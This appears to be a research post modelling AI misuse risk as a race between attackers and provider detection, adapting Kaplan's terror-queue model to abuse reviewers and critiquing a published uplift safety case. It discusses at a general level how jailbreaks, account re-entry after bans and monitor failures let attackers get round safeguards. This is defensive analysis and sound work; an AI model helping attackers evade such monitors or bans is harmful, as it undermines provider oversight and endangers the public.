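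A better AI model can increase any of these four factors. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and finds that all four contribute to the added risk, with none dominating. A race model covers only what happens within an attempt, so the number of attempts, which is hard to estimate, has to come from another source.

Suppose 40 people a year attempt the five-stage project and each has a 9.5% chance of completing it, so 3.8 finish on average. If a new model attracts twice as many attackers, the completion probability stays the same but the expected number of completions doubles to 7.6. To get back to 3.8, the provider has to reduce its mean detection time from 10 days to about seven. If the harm were of the early kind, the provider would need a mean detection time of 20 hours to offset the doubling.

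### When attempts succeed together

Expected harm is enough to compare the average harm under two policies, but it doesn't give the chance of a rare catastrophe. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) proposes defining risk as the whole set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. The average is one summary of that set. Murray and colleagues calculate the full range of outcomes by repeatedly drawing random values for every factor, which lets them say, for example, "there is an X% chance that annual damage exceeds Y dollars".

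Statements of this kind depend on whether attempts succeed independently. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year and each has a 0.1% chance of ending in a catastrophe. On average there are 0.1 catastrophes a year. Suppose instead that no attempt can succeed in 99 years out of 100, but in the remaining year a weakness in the safeguards gives every attempt a 10% chance. The average is still 0.1 catastrophes a year.

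| 100 attempts in a year (illustrative example) | Independent attempts | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected catastrophes | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| Chance of five or more | 1 in 14 million | 0.98% |

With the shared weakness, years with any catastrophe are much rarer, but each would bring ten on average. Which is worse depends on the harm. Ten simultaneous outbreaks could overwhelm hospitals that could have handled them one at a time. Insurers face the same problem because they can pay for independent losses out of each year's premiums, but not for a year in which most customers claim at once. *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Bohme and Kataria, 2006) starts from the observation that computer worms and viruses cause many failures at once, which people in the field had named as a major obstacle to insuring against them.

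If all attempts in a year share an uncertain success probability $\Theta$ and are otherwise independent, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - E\left[(1-\Theta)^n\right]$$

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* applies this formula to a defender's repeated attempts to resolve a security question. It shows that the average of $\Theta$ and the correlation between attempts are not enough to determine the chance of at least one success. In one of its examples, $\Theta$ can take any value between 0 and 1. In another, it is either 0 or 0.19. Both have an average success probability of 10% and a correlation of 0.1 between any two attempts, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 90% in the first and 53% in the second.

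Everyone who tries to misuse an AI model faces the same model and the same monitor, so a single weakness can help all of them. A jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its restrictions, can shorten everyone's completion time once it spreads, and a fault in the monitor can lengthen everyone's detection time. If the monitor in the running example stopped working for 30 days, 56% of the five-stage attackers who started on the first day would finish before it worked again, whereas normally only 9.5% ever finish.

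Clymer and colleagues assume that attempts are independent. Their safety case sets its threshold for expected harm, so a shared weakness does not invalidate the calculation as long as the average success probability is right. But that average has to include the bad years. In the example with the shared weakness, a provider reviewing ten years of records would have a 90% chance of finding no successful attempts, and could easily conclude that the expected harm was close to zero.

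## Many attackers and a limited number of reviewers

The same group of people investigates all the attackers who face a given model and monitor. An investigator working on one case is not looking for others. If detection depends on investigators, each attacker's detection hazard falls as the number of attackers rises.

### Kaplan's terror queue

Kaplan modelled this problem for undercover agents who look for terrorist plots. In his terror queue, plots are the customers and agents are the servers. Unlike customers in a shop, plots are hidden, so an agent has to find one before dealing with it. Some agents can therefore be free while plots remain undetected.

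New plots start at random, $n$ per year on average. Each undetected plot has a constant hazard $a$ of ending in an attack. The government has $f$ agents, and each free agent finds each undetected plot at rate $\delta$. An agent who finds a plot infiltrates it, stays with it until the authorities stop it, and then goes back to searching. The infiltration lasts an exponentially distributed time with mean $1/\rho$.

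Let $x$ be the number of undetected plots and $y$ the number of detected ones, which is also the number of busy agents. With $f-y$ agents free, each undetected plot faces a detection hazard of $g = \delta(f-y)$. Once the numbers have settled, two balances hold:

$$n = a x + \delta x (f-y)$$

$$\delta x (f-y) = \rho y$$

In the first, the number of new plots equals the number that end in attacks plus the number that agents find. In the second, agents open new cases as fast as they close old ones.

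In Kaplan's example, 100 plots start each year and take a year on average. There are 30 agents, $\delta$ is 0.1 per year, and $\rho$ is 4 per year, so a case takes three months on average. The equations give 15 busy agents and 40 undetected plots. Agents stop 60 of the 100 plots each year, and the other 40 end in attacks. The equations ignore random fluctuations, but Kaplan's full probability model gives almost the same averages, 14.97 busy agents and 40.12 undetected plots.

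This is the simplest race, except that the detection hazard depends on the workload. With 15 agents free, $g$ is 1.5 per year and the completion probability is $a/(a+g) = 1/2.5 = 40\%$. If all 30 agents were always free, $g$ would be 3 and the completion probability would be 25%, as in the running example. The agents could close up to 120 cases a year, more than the number of plots, but only if they spent no time searching.

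When Kaplan's equations are solved for 200 plots a year, double the original number, only about eight agents are free and the completion probability rises to 56%. Successful attacks increase from 40 to 112 a year, whereas they would only double if the completion probability stayed fixed. Near the original numbers, each additional plot adds about 0.57 successful attacks, of which 0.40 comes from its own chance of success and 0.17 from other plots that agents miss because they are busy with it.

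Kaplan chose the detection rate $\delta x(f-y)$ for simplicity. He notes that it is hard to argue for one form over another, so the exact percentages depend on an untested assumption.

### More agents or faster work

In a presentation of the model, Kaplan lists four ways to reduce successful attacks: delaying the attackers, improving detection, speeding up interdiction (stopping a detected plot) and using more agents. His equations give the effect of each.

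| Change (calculated from Kaplan's equations) | Free agents | Plots stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 30 | 60% |
| Agents close cases twice as fast | 21 of 30 | 68% |
| Plots take twice as long | 12 of 30 | 71% |
| Agents find plots at twice the rate | 12 of 30 | 71% |
| Twice as many agents | 40 of 60 | 80% |

Doubling the number of agents helps most because it doubles capacity for both searching and casework. A second doubling, to 120 agents, raises the share of plots stopped only to 91%.

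Kaplan (2013), in *Staffing models for covert counterterrorism agencies*, asks how many agents are needed to prevent a given share of attacks. Rearranging the two balance equations gives an answer for a share $p$:

$$f = \frac{np}{\rho} + \frac{a}{\delta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term is the number of agents busy with cases, which can't exceed 25 in the example. The second is the number searching, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Stopping 80% of plots takes 20 busy agents and 40 searching ones, while stopping 99% takes 25 and 990.

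According to the abstract of a talk by Kaplan (2013), *Terror Queue Staffing and the Duration of Terror Plots*, staffing formulas of this kind hold whenever a plot's detection hazard stays proportional to its attack hazard, even if both hazards change over time. The formulas could therefore cover an attacker whose hazard of finishing rises with each stage, provided that the detection hazard rises in proportion.

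When agents are plentiful, the workload hardly affects the detection rate. The research institute IIASA reports a calculation by Kaplan that doubling the number of FBI agents raises the detection rate from 80% to 89%. The simplest race gives the same figures, since doubling $g$ from $4a$ to $8a$ raises the share stopped from 4/5 to 8/9. The FBI had about 2,400 agents working on terrorism, while *Terror Queues and the Duration of Terror Plots* (Kaplan, 2012) estimated that only about three jihadi plots were under way in the United States at a time.

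The value of more agents also depends on how fast attackers work. Seidl, Kaplan and colleagues (2016) weigh the damage from attacks against the cost of agents in *Optimal control of a terror queue*. They find that it makes sense to deploy many agents against moderately fast attackers but relatively few against very slow or very fast ones. Agents get many chances to find slow attackers anyway, and they can do little about fast ones.

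Kaplan's example shows the same pattern. By calculation, going from 30 to 60 agents stops nine more of the 100 plots if plots take ten years on average, 20 more if they take a year, 14 more if they take five weeks, and fewer than three more if they take under four days.

### False alarms and late interdiction

Agents also spend time on plots that don't exist. In an extended version of the model, each free agent starts on false cases at rate $\eta$ and takes $1/\varphi$ on average to recognise the mistake. Once the numbers have settled, there are $\eta/\varphi$ agents on false cases for every agent who is searching, so only a fraction $\varphi/(\eta+\varphi)$ of the agents not working on real plots are searching. For real plots, this has the same effect as multiplying $\delta$ by that fraction.

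If $\eta$ equals $\varphi$, false alarms halve the effective detection rate. Applying this to Kaplan's example lowers the share of plots stopped from 60% to 48%. Of the 30 agents, about 12 work on real plots, nine work on false ones, and nine are searching. If false cases also take three months, 36 false alarms a year are enough to cause this drop, fewer than the 48 real detections. Getting back to 60% would take 45 agents.

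Real investigators may face many more false alarms than that. Kaplan's presentation cites a US Justice Department audit that found the FBI had documented about 108,000 potential terrorism-related threats between July 2004 and November 2007. The overwhelming majority had no connection to terrorism.

Kaplan uses suicide bombings in Israel to illustrate the effect of many false alarms. Israeli security agency data for 2000 to 2007 imply an average of 19 successful attacks and 66 foiled ones a year, so the authorities stopped 78%. Kaplan assumes that there are 50 undercover teams and that only 10% of the plots they act on are real. Under these assumptions, about 37 teams are busy with false plots, four are busy with real ones, and nine are searching for plots. His equations imply that without false alarms, the same teams would stop 95% of attacks, and fewer than five a year would succeed. The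 number of teams and the 10% are assumptions, so this is not an estimate of what Israel could have achieved.

Kaplan also makes the optimistic assumption that the authorities always stop a plot in time once an agent has found it. Suppose instead that detected plots can still end in attacks at the same rate $a$ as undetected ones. Each detected plot is then in a second race, between completion at rate $a = 1$ and interdiction at rate 4, and one in five is completed before the authorities stop it.

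This reduces the calculated share of plots stopped in the original example from 60% to 51%. Each successful attack also frees an agent early, so agents detect 63% of plots instead of 60%, and the share stopped falls by less than a fifth, which would have left 48%. With both late interdiction and the false alarms that halve detection, agents stop 40% of plots.

### Counting the plots nobody has found

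Kaplan also uses the model to estimate the number of undetected plots from the number of busy agents, which an agency knows. In the example, every two additional busy agents imply about one more undetected plot on average. This is weak evidence, however, because the correlation between the two numbers is about 0.2, so knowing the number of busy agents removes only about 4% of the variance in the number of undetected plots.

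Kaplan tested a different estimate in a simulation with 100 new plots a year for three years, after which the rate suddenly changes without the agency's knowledge. At the end of the fourth year, the agency adds up that year's successful attacks and detected plots, treats the total as the yearly number of new plots, and uses the balance equations to estimate how many plots are still hidden. He ran the simulation 1,000 times for each new rate.

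| New plots per year after the shift | Agency's estimate of that rate | Undetected plots | Agency's estimate of undetected plots | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 7.1 |
| 100 (no change) | 101 | 40.1 | 40.6 | 6.5 |
| 150 | 125 | 64.5 | 55.8 | 10.9 |

The error grows surprisingly little because two mistakes partly cancel out. After a rise to 150, the agency underestimates the new rate, which makes its estimate of undetected plots too low. But it also assumes the number of undetected plots has already settled at its new level, when it is still climbing, which pushes the estimate up. Kaplan calculates that in this example the number takes almost two years to cover 95% of the distance to a new steady state.

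Unlike an AI provider, the simulated agency knows the model's other parameters exactly and sees every successful attack. When someone gets all the help they want from an AI model, the provider may never find out. Suppose an agency in Kaplan's example could see only its 15 busy agents and 60 interdictions a year. These numbers would fit 40 undetected plots with $\delta = 0.1$ and 400 with $\delta = 0.01$ equally well. In the second case, 460 plots start each year, and the agents stop only 13% of them.

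### From agents to reviewers

Most terms in the terror queue have a counterpart in an AI service.

| Terror queue | AI service |
|---|---|
| A new plot starts | An attacker first misuses the model |
| A plot ends in an attack | The attacker has all the help they need |
| Free agent | Reviewer looking for new cases |
| Busy agent | Reviewer working on an open case |
| Time from detection to interdiction | Enforcement delay |

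The analogy is weakest where software does the reviewing. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes classifiers that detect violations and enforce the company's rules in real time. The number of bans also suggests that people don't decide most of them. If each of the 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 had taken a reviewer ten minutes, Anthropic would have needed more than 2,000 full-time reviewers for bans alone.

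Automatic bans also help reviewers find other attackers. Suppose that in Kaplan's example software stops plots by itself at a hazard of 1.5 per year, the same hazard the agents originally contributed. The completion probability then falls from 40% to 23%. It would fall only to 25% if the agents' own hazard stayed at 1.5, but that hazard rises because the software leaves them fewer cases, so about 19 agents are free instead of 15.

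Automation still creates some work for people. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 398,000 appeals in the same half-year, of which about 11% succeeded. At ten minutes each, these would occupy about 75 full-time reviewers. A lawsuit described in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) alleges that OpenAI's automated system deactivated a man's account in August 2025 for "Mass Casualty Weapons". According to the complaint, a human reviewer decided the next day that this was a mistake, and the man went on to use ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend. If so, the review took staff time and undid a ban that would have prevented harm.

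Another difference is that detection at an AI company doesn't have to wait for a free reviewer. Monitors keep flagging accounts when every reviewer is busy, and outsiders send tips. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. In the terror queue, a shortage of agents leaves plots unnoticed, but a shortage of reviewers at an AI company can instead leave flagged accounts waiting, which lengthens the enforcement delay.

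*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* says that to keep such a line under control, the work arriving at each stage of review must stay below that stage's capacity. Delays become long well before arrivals reach that limit. Suppose a team can close ten cases a day on average, handles the oldest first, and bans attackers as soon as it has reviewed them. If $\lambda$ cases arrive per day at random and review times are exponentially distributed, the mean time from flag to ban is $1/(10-\lambda)$ days. The completion probabilities below use the running example's means of 30 days to completion and ten days to detection.

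| Cases per day (illustrative example) | Mean time from flag to ban | Completion probability |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Half a day | 26% |
| 9 | 1 day | 27% |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 30% |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 44% |

A rise from 9 to 9.9 cases a day is only 10%, and all the extra cases could be false alarms. Above ten a day, the backlog keeps growing.

False alarms probably make up most of the reviewers' workload, because attackers are rare. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* considers a checker that accepts 90% of correct reports and 1% of incorrect ones. If one report in 100 is correct, only 48% of the reports it accepts are correct. If one account in 10,000 belonged to an attacker, fewer than 1% of the flags from a monitor with the same error rates would be right.

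The provider can shorten the line by flagging fewer accounts, but it then misses more attackers. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the capacity for human review limits how many false alarms a monitor may raise, and the monitor should catch as much misuse as possible within that limit. A fixed threshold can be wasteful when the workload varies. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies this problem on social media platforms. In 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million per reviewer. The paper proposes sending a post to a reviewer only if the expected loss from leaving the decision to software exceeds the loss from delaying other posts, which is judged by the length of the line.

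Reviewers can also take the most dangerous cases first. In the example with 9.9 cases a day, suppose software marks a tenth of them as urgent and reviewers interrupt other cases to handle those. The mean time from flag to ban falls from ten days to less than three hours for urgent cases and rises to 11 days for the rest. A dangerous attacker whom the software wrongly marks as routine therefore has, on average, an extra day before being banned.

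A harmless case wrongly marked as urgent delays every case behind it. Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024), in *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, show how to set priorities that allow for the classifier's known error rates. They also find that standard accuracy measures can be a poor guide to which classifier will keep the harm from delays low. A provider that chooses its monitor by accuracy alone could therefore take longer to ban the most dangerous attackers.

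The volume of cases may also change too quickly for a steady-state model. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 and about eight times as many in the following six months. This matters less if attacks are short, because the number of undetected attackers then adjusts quickly. In Kaplan's model, most of the adjustment takes less than a month if attacks take 30 days on average to complete and casework is faster.

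Finally, one attacker can have several accounts. In the terror queue, one agent deals with one plot, and stopping the plot closes the case. If an attacker has three accounts and reviewers have to work through them one after another, each case takes three times as long. In Kaplan's example, cases would then last nine months instead of three, and by calculation the share of plots stopped would fall from 60% to 33%. Linking the accounts would avoid this if reviewers could then handle them as one case. Isak and Dressman call it a critical next step to find out which ways of linking activity still work when attackers adapt.

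Attackers might also respond to the number of reviewers. *Differential Terror Queue Games* (Wrzaczek, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) models terrorists who choose how often to attack and a government that chooses how many agents to employ. In such a model, hiring more reviewers could change how many attackers try as well as how many succeed.

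## The uplift model in a published safety case

In the uplift model that Clymer and colleagues built for their example safety case in May 2025, an attacker loses by giving up, whereas in a ban race the attacker loses when the provider ends their access. Each attacker in the uplift model will spend only a limited amount of time on a project, and safeguards, including bans, use up some of that time.

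The model estimates the expected harm per year with the protected AI assistant, minus the expected harm if the assistant did not exist. The attackers are novices with less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if they spend more than two weeks on it. The paper mostly leaves the type of harm open, but its equations include the term "PPP synthesis", which presumably means making a potential pandemic pathogen.

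### Inputs and equations

Experts on the threat estimate four of the inputs: the number $n$ of attempts per year, the damage $L$ per success, the distribution of the time $T$ that attackers will invest, and the success curve $p_{\text{none}}(t)$, which gives the chance that someone who invests $t$ days without AI succeeds.

Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help the experts estimate two more. One is $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$, the success curve for attackers who use the model with no safeguards. The other is $Q$, the number of harmful requests such an attacker makes per day. Finally, a red team, a group paid to attack the safeguards, supplies $V(r)$, the total time an attacker loses to safeguards while getting $r$ requests answered. (The paper writes $a$, $D$ and $E(r)$ for $n$, $L$ and $V(r)$.)

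The risk in any scenario is

$$R = nL\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $f_T$ is the probability density of $T$. The integral is the average chance of success over all attackers, from those who soon lose interest to those who persist for a year. The uplift is the difference between two such risks:

$$U = R_{\text{post}} - R_{\text{none}}$$

Nobody estimates the success curve for the protected model, $p_{\text{post}}$, directly. The model derives it by stretching the unprotected curve:

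$$p_{\text{post}}\left(\frac{r}{Q} + V(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

Suppose an attacker working with the unprotected model makes three requests a day, or 90 in 30 days. If getting those 90 requests past the safeguards takes another 20 days, the attacker's chance of success after 50 days with safeguards is the same as after 30 days without them.

The paper's equation for $R_{\text{none}}$ misprints $p_{\text{none}}$ as $p_{\text{pre}}$, the curve for the unprotected AI. The surrounding text describes a scenario without the assistant, and $p_{\text{none}}$ appears in the list of inputs but in no equation. As printed, the equation would compare the protected model with the unprotected one, so the uplift could never be positive, however weak the safeguards.

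### Measuring the time that safeguards cost

To measure $V(r)$, threat experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole project. Red-team members try to get them answered, and a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 by how close it comes to the unprotected model's answer. Each member's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer then combines and extrapolates the curves.

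Several of the rules favour the red team. Members can start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers in a particular order. They can also keep submitting guesses, limited only in how often, while a real attacker loses time by acting on a wrong answer. Both rules lower $V(r)$ and raise the estimated risk, which is the safer direction for an error. A bored red team would make the estimated risk too low, so the paper proposes paying bonuses for success, barring contractors from holding shares in the company, and having the developer drop those who do much worse than their peers.

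### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the unprotected success curve is $1-e^{-t/200}$ and that the time attackers will invest is exponential with a mean of 60 days. The average chance of success is

$$\int_0^\infty \left(1-e^{-t/200}\right)\frac{e^{-t/60}}{60}\,dt = \frac{1/200}{1/200+1/60} \approx 23\%$$

This is the formula for the simplest race, $a/(a+g)$, with the quitting rate in place of the detection hazard. It gives the probability that an attacker who finishes at a rate of 1/200 per day and quits at a rate of 1/60 per day will finish before quitting.

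Safeguards that double the time needed raise the 200 to 400 and lower the chance of success to 13%, while safeguards that multiply the time by ten lower the chance to 2.9%. To calculate uplift, suppose also that the success curve without AI is $1-e^{-t/1000}$.

| Scenario (illustrative example) | Chance of success | Difference from no AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.7% | |
| Unprotected AI | 23% | +17 points |
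| Safeguards double the time needed | 13% | +7.4 points |
| Safeguards multiply it by ten | 2.9% | −2.7 points |

The last row would mean that releasing the AI makes the public safer than withholding it. This is an artefact of the equations, in which attackers keep using the AI however much the safeguards slow them down. A sensible attacker would go back to books and search engines, so the chance of success should not fall below 5.7%. A developer applying the model would have to add that floor.

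Persistent attackers account for most of the risk. In the unprotected case, the 37% of attackers who will invest more than 60 days achieve 69% of successes. The example ignores the paper's two-week minimum, but attackers who invest less than two weeks contribute only 3% of successes.

The results also depend on whether an attacker spends time on evasion once or repeatedly. Spending $v$ days on it once, at the start, multiplies the chance of success by $e^{-v/60}$, the share of attackers willing to invest that long. One day lowers the chance only from 23.1% to 22.7%, and halving it takes 42 days.

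Measured evasion times are much shorter than that. AISI found that experts needed 40 times as long to find jailbreaks for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that finding universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests, took minutes for the earlier model generation and several hours for the later one. If an attacker had to spend those hours only once in a 60-day project, the 40-fold increase would make almost no difference.

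In the example safety case, the developer trains the model and its filters on newly discovered jailbreaks every 24 hours, so that attackers have to keep spending time finding new ones. If each update forced the attacker to spend a working day finding a new jailbreak, and each jailbreak allowed one day of useful requests, the project would take twice as long and the chance of success would fall to 13%. But AISI's times for finding jailbreaks come from experts. Novices might need longer, or might save the time by using a jailbreak that someone else has published.

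### A ban as lost time

In Clymer and colleagues' main evaluation, the developer tells red-team members when it would have banned them, adds time to their score, and lets them continue. The developer could instead ban them like any other users, but Clymer and colleagues advise against this because people who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks, which makes the results more volatile.

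A second red team determines how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks a banned user faces when opening a new account. Some methods are illegal, so experts estimate how long those would take. The developer needs to run this *ban evaluation* only once for a given set of checks.

The effect on the race can be calculated. Let $a$ be the completion hazard, $q$ the quitting rate, and $g$ the rate of bans per day of work on the project, and let each ban cost $b$ days. If attackers keep their progress and can quit while they wait, their chance of success is

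$$\frac{a}{a+q+g\left(1-e^{-qb}\right)}$$

The term $1-e^{-qb}$ is the chance that a banned attacker gives up before getting back in. Suppose that attackers in the example are banned after every ten days of work on average. If bans are final, 4.1% of attackers succeed. If each ban delays an attacker by ten days, 13.5% succeed, because only 15% of banned attackers quit during the wait. A ten-day delay therefore has the same effect as an 85% chance of re-entry.

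If identity checks permanently keep some banned attackers out, the effect on them can't be expressed as a number of added days. The developer would then need to know both the share of attackers who never get back in and how long the others take to return.

The equations include detection time and enforcement delay only indirectly, through the number of requests an attacker gets answered before each ban. The model also leaves out any reduction in risk from arrests, although the developer in the example reports the worst cases to the authorities.

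### When safeguards suddenly fail

Clymer and colleagues test whether responding within a month, as the developer promises, is fast enough by simulating attackers who start at random times. At a chosen moment in the simulation, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. The risk, averaged over many runs, crosses the threshold three months later, so a one-month response leaves two months to spare.

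The simulation assumes that when safeguards fail, attackers keep the progress they have made and continue at the speed of the unprotected model. In the worked example, an attacker who has spent 100 days against safeguards that slow progress tenfold has a 4.9% chance of success, the same as after ten days with the unprotected model. Thirty days after the safeguards fail, the attacker has made as much progress as in 40 days with the unprotected model, and the chance is 18%.

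The pseudo-code in the paper's appendix appears to count the earlier progress twice. It calculates the 18%, which already includes the first 100 days, and then adds the 4.9% again to get 23%. At the moment of failure, this doubles every attacker's chance of success, which gives a probability greater than one for anyone already above 50%. The error would make the risk cross the threshold too early, so correcting it would lengthen the three months.

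The pseudo-code measures how long an attacker has persisted from the start of the simulation instead of the start of the current attempt, which seems to be a second slip. In a long simulation, this would make the risk fall towards zero, but the published curve levels off. The code behind the figure was presumably different from the printed version.

The choice of when to count a success affects the result more. The pseudo-code counts it on the day the attacker stops investing time, even if they got what they needed weeks earlier. This hardly matters over a whole year, but it makes the risk appear to rise slowly just after the safeguards fail, because an attempt that ends the next day has had only one day of help without safeguards.

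The difference is large in the worked example with tenfold safeguards and 100 attempts per year.

| Days since the safeguards failed (illustrative example) | Successes per year, counted when the attempt ends | Successes per year, counted when they happen |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Just after | 2.9 | 29 |
| 10 | 6.8 | 28 |
| 30 | 13 | 26 |
| 90 | 20 | 24 |
| Long after | 23 | 23 |

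If the threshold were twice the protected level, the risk would cross it after about a week by the first count and immediately by the second. The immediate jump occurs because the hazard is constant, so every attacker already at work could finish the next day. If attackers still had several stages to complete, the risk would rise more gradually. Either way, the three-month figure comes from one set of example parameters and doesn't justify a one-month promise in general.

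The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt misuse, although news of one could attract more of them. The month begins only when the developer notices the problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access, and outside vendors, not Anthropic, vetted them. The example safety case supports its claim that safeguards will stay in place with the developer's own procedures and the judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them. Neither rules out a gap that the developer created.

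### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error would overstate the risk.

| Assumption | How it could understate the risk |
|---|---|
| Success takes at least two weeks | AI lets someone succeed within days |
| A fixed number of attempts, spread evenly over the year | A better model attracts more attackers |
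| Attempts are independent | One weakness helps many attackers at once |
| AI affects risk only through the time needed | AI also increases the damage per success |
| Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | Attackers skip requests that cost too much time |
| Attackers make a fixed number of requests per day and gain little from more | Some attackers finish faster by asking more |

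A developer can deal with the second by assuming many attempts. The third matters more for the chance of several catastrophes in the same year than for the average harm. A developer could handle the fourth by raising $L$ in the scenario with AI, though the published equations use the same value with and without AI.

The fifth is harder to make conservative. Suppose an AI saves an attacker two weeks on one question and an hour on each of 50 others, while evading the safeguards adds half a day per question. The attacker would ask the AI only the first question and look up the rest elsewhere. The model counts the delay for all 51 questions, a total of more than 25 days, and so overestimates the protection.

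For the sixth, the paper advises setting the number of requests per day, $Q$, at an upper limit. This is conservative when the developer tests how quickly it can patch jailbreaks, because the red team gets more answers from each jailbreak before it is patched. But in the equation for $p_{\text{post}}$, a higher $Q$ means that the same progress takes more requests, so attackers lose more time to safeguards.

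In the worked example, suppose getting each request past the safeguards takes a third of a day. With three requests a day, the project takes twice as long and 13% of attackers succeed. If attackers actually need only one request a day, the project takes a third longer and 18% succeed. Using the upper limit of three requests therefore makes the safeguards look better than they are. The two effects cancel if attackers only have to find one new jailbreak per patch, but not if every request takes effort or risks a ban.

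Real attackers may need fewer than three requests a day. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic expects a non-expert working on a biological weapon to need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

### Limits and later work

Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy and urge caution wherever a safety case is sensitive to the model's details. They expect difficulty with very fast threats, and also with threats that have many routes to harm, because no set of test requests is likely to cover every route. Making every input conservative is only a partial solution, because too many false alarms would burden companies for no benefit.

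The paper's defence of the model is that "an uncertain model is generally more helpful than no model at all". This is persuasive when a developer uses the model to decide what to improve. The worked example uses invented numbers, but it still suggests that making attackers find a new jailbreak every day can reduce risk more than making the first one 40 times harder to find. The defence is weaker for the safety case, which has to show that risk is below a threshold. If plausible inputs put the risk anywhere from a tenth of the threshold to ten times it, the model cannot support that claim.

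No developer appears to have published a safety case with these curves filled in. In late 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described the adoption of safety cases as limited and their suitability for general-purpose AI as contested. It also noted that companies lack clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk and linking a model's capabilities to them.

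Anthropic's risk report makes a similar argument without the equations. The company assumes that a biological attack takes months and sustained help, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work on many questions without making the answers worse, and considers short-lived ones less dangerous. Like the hypothetical developer, it pays up to $45,000 for each reported jailbreak and hires firms to watch black markets for them. It concludes that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk is very low but not negligible.

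Anthropic says it is unsure whether someone could get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. If so, $V(r)$ in the uplift model would cover only that session, and the safeguards would delay the attacker very little over the whole project. Anthropic says its filters would still reduce the risk, but it is less confident about how much.

Other models of misuse represent safeguards more simply. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which compares ways of releasing AI models whose weights anyone can download, assumes that safeguards deter a fixed share of opportunistic misuse, even though skilled users can remove them. In the uplift model, safeguards that attackers need to evade only once have the same effect, since they stop only attackers unwilling to spend the time. Safeguards that took five days to remove would deter 8% of the attackers in the worked example.

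*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) also multiplies attempts, chance of success and harm per success, and subtracts the harm without AI from the harm with it. It accounts for release conditions with a single multiplier, which is 1 for public access through a company's interface, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for downloadable weights. The researchers assumed these values. An uplift model could help estimate such a multiplier from red-team results. In the worked example, doubling the time needed multiplies the risk by 0.57, and increasing the time tenfold multiplies it by 0.13.

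*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* measures uplift as a ratio of success probabilities instead of a difference in harm. In the worked example, unprotected AI has a ratio of about 4. The ratio would be the same if both probabilities were a hundred times smaller, but AI would then add only a hundredth as many successes. That model also assumes attackers can get access to the AI, so it cannot show what a ban achieves.

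Both ways of measuring uplift require knowing how often people succeed with and without AI. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should measure this by comparing what human participants can do with an advanced model and with conventional tools. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to support any numerical threshold.

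## Which parameters can be estimated

The examples so far use invented numbers. A provider could replace some of them with measurements from its own records, but it would have to guess others almost entirely.

| Parameter, easiest first | Best available data | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement delay | The provider's own logs | Averages mix urgent cases with routine ones |
| Detection of planted test accounts | Tests with known start dates | Testers may not behave like attackers |
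| Detection time of real attackers | Ban records | Attackers whom nobody caught are missing |
| Re-entry | New accounts linked to banned ones | Returns that nobody recognised are missing |
| Completion time | Trials with volunteers or red teams | Few people finish, and none is a real attacker |
| Attempt rate | Ban counts and intelligence reports | It depends on the decisions of unknown people |
| Never-detected share | Tips from outsiders | An attacker not caught yet looks the same as one who never will be |

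Enforcement delay is the easiest parameter to estimate because the provider's systems record when a monitor flagged an account and when the account lost access. The provider can therefore calculate the delay for every closed case, but it still has to choose which cases to average. Suppose 99% of bans are for spam and take effect immediately, while the other 1% are for weapons research and take ten days. The average delay is then 2.4 hours, which is far too low for the bans that matter most. The provider also has to include cases still under review, since many of the slowest are among them.

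### What ban records leave out

Detection time is harder to estimate because ban records contain only attackers whom the provider caught. Suppose it catches half of all attackers after an exponential time with a mean of five days, and never catches the other half. The records then show a mean detection time of five days. An analyst who applied this figure to everyone would calculate that $e^{-30/5}$, or 0.25%, of attackers escape detection during a 30-day project. The true share is

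$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.0025 \approx 50.1\%$$

which is about 200 times as high. Collecting more records doesn't help. A million bans would pin down the five days very precisely and still contain no information about the other half.

The records are biased even if the provider could eventually detect every attacker. In the running example, detection takes 10 days on average, but some attackers finish first. If those attackers then stop using the service, the provider catches only the others, after 7.5 days on average. Using 7.5 days as the mean detection time would give a completion probability of 20% instead of 25%.

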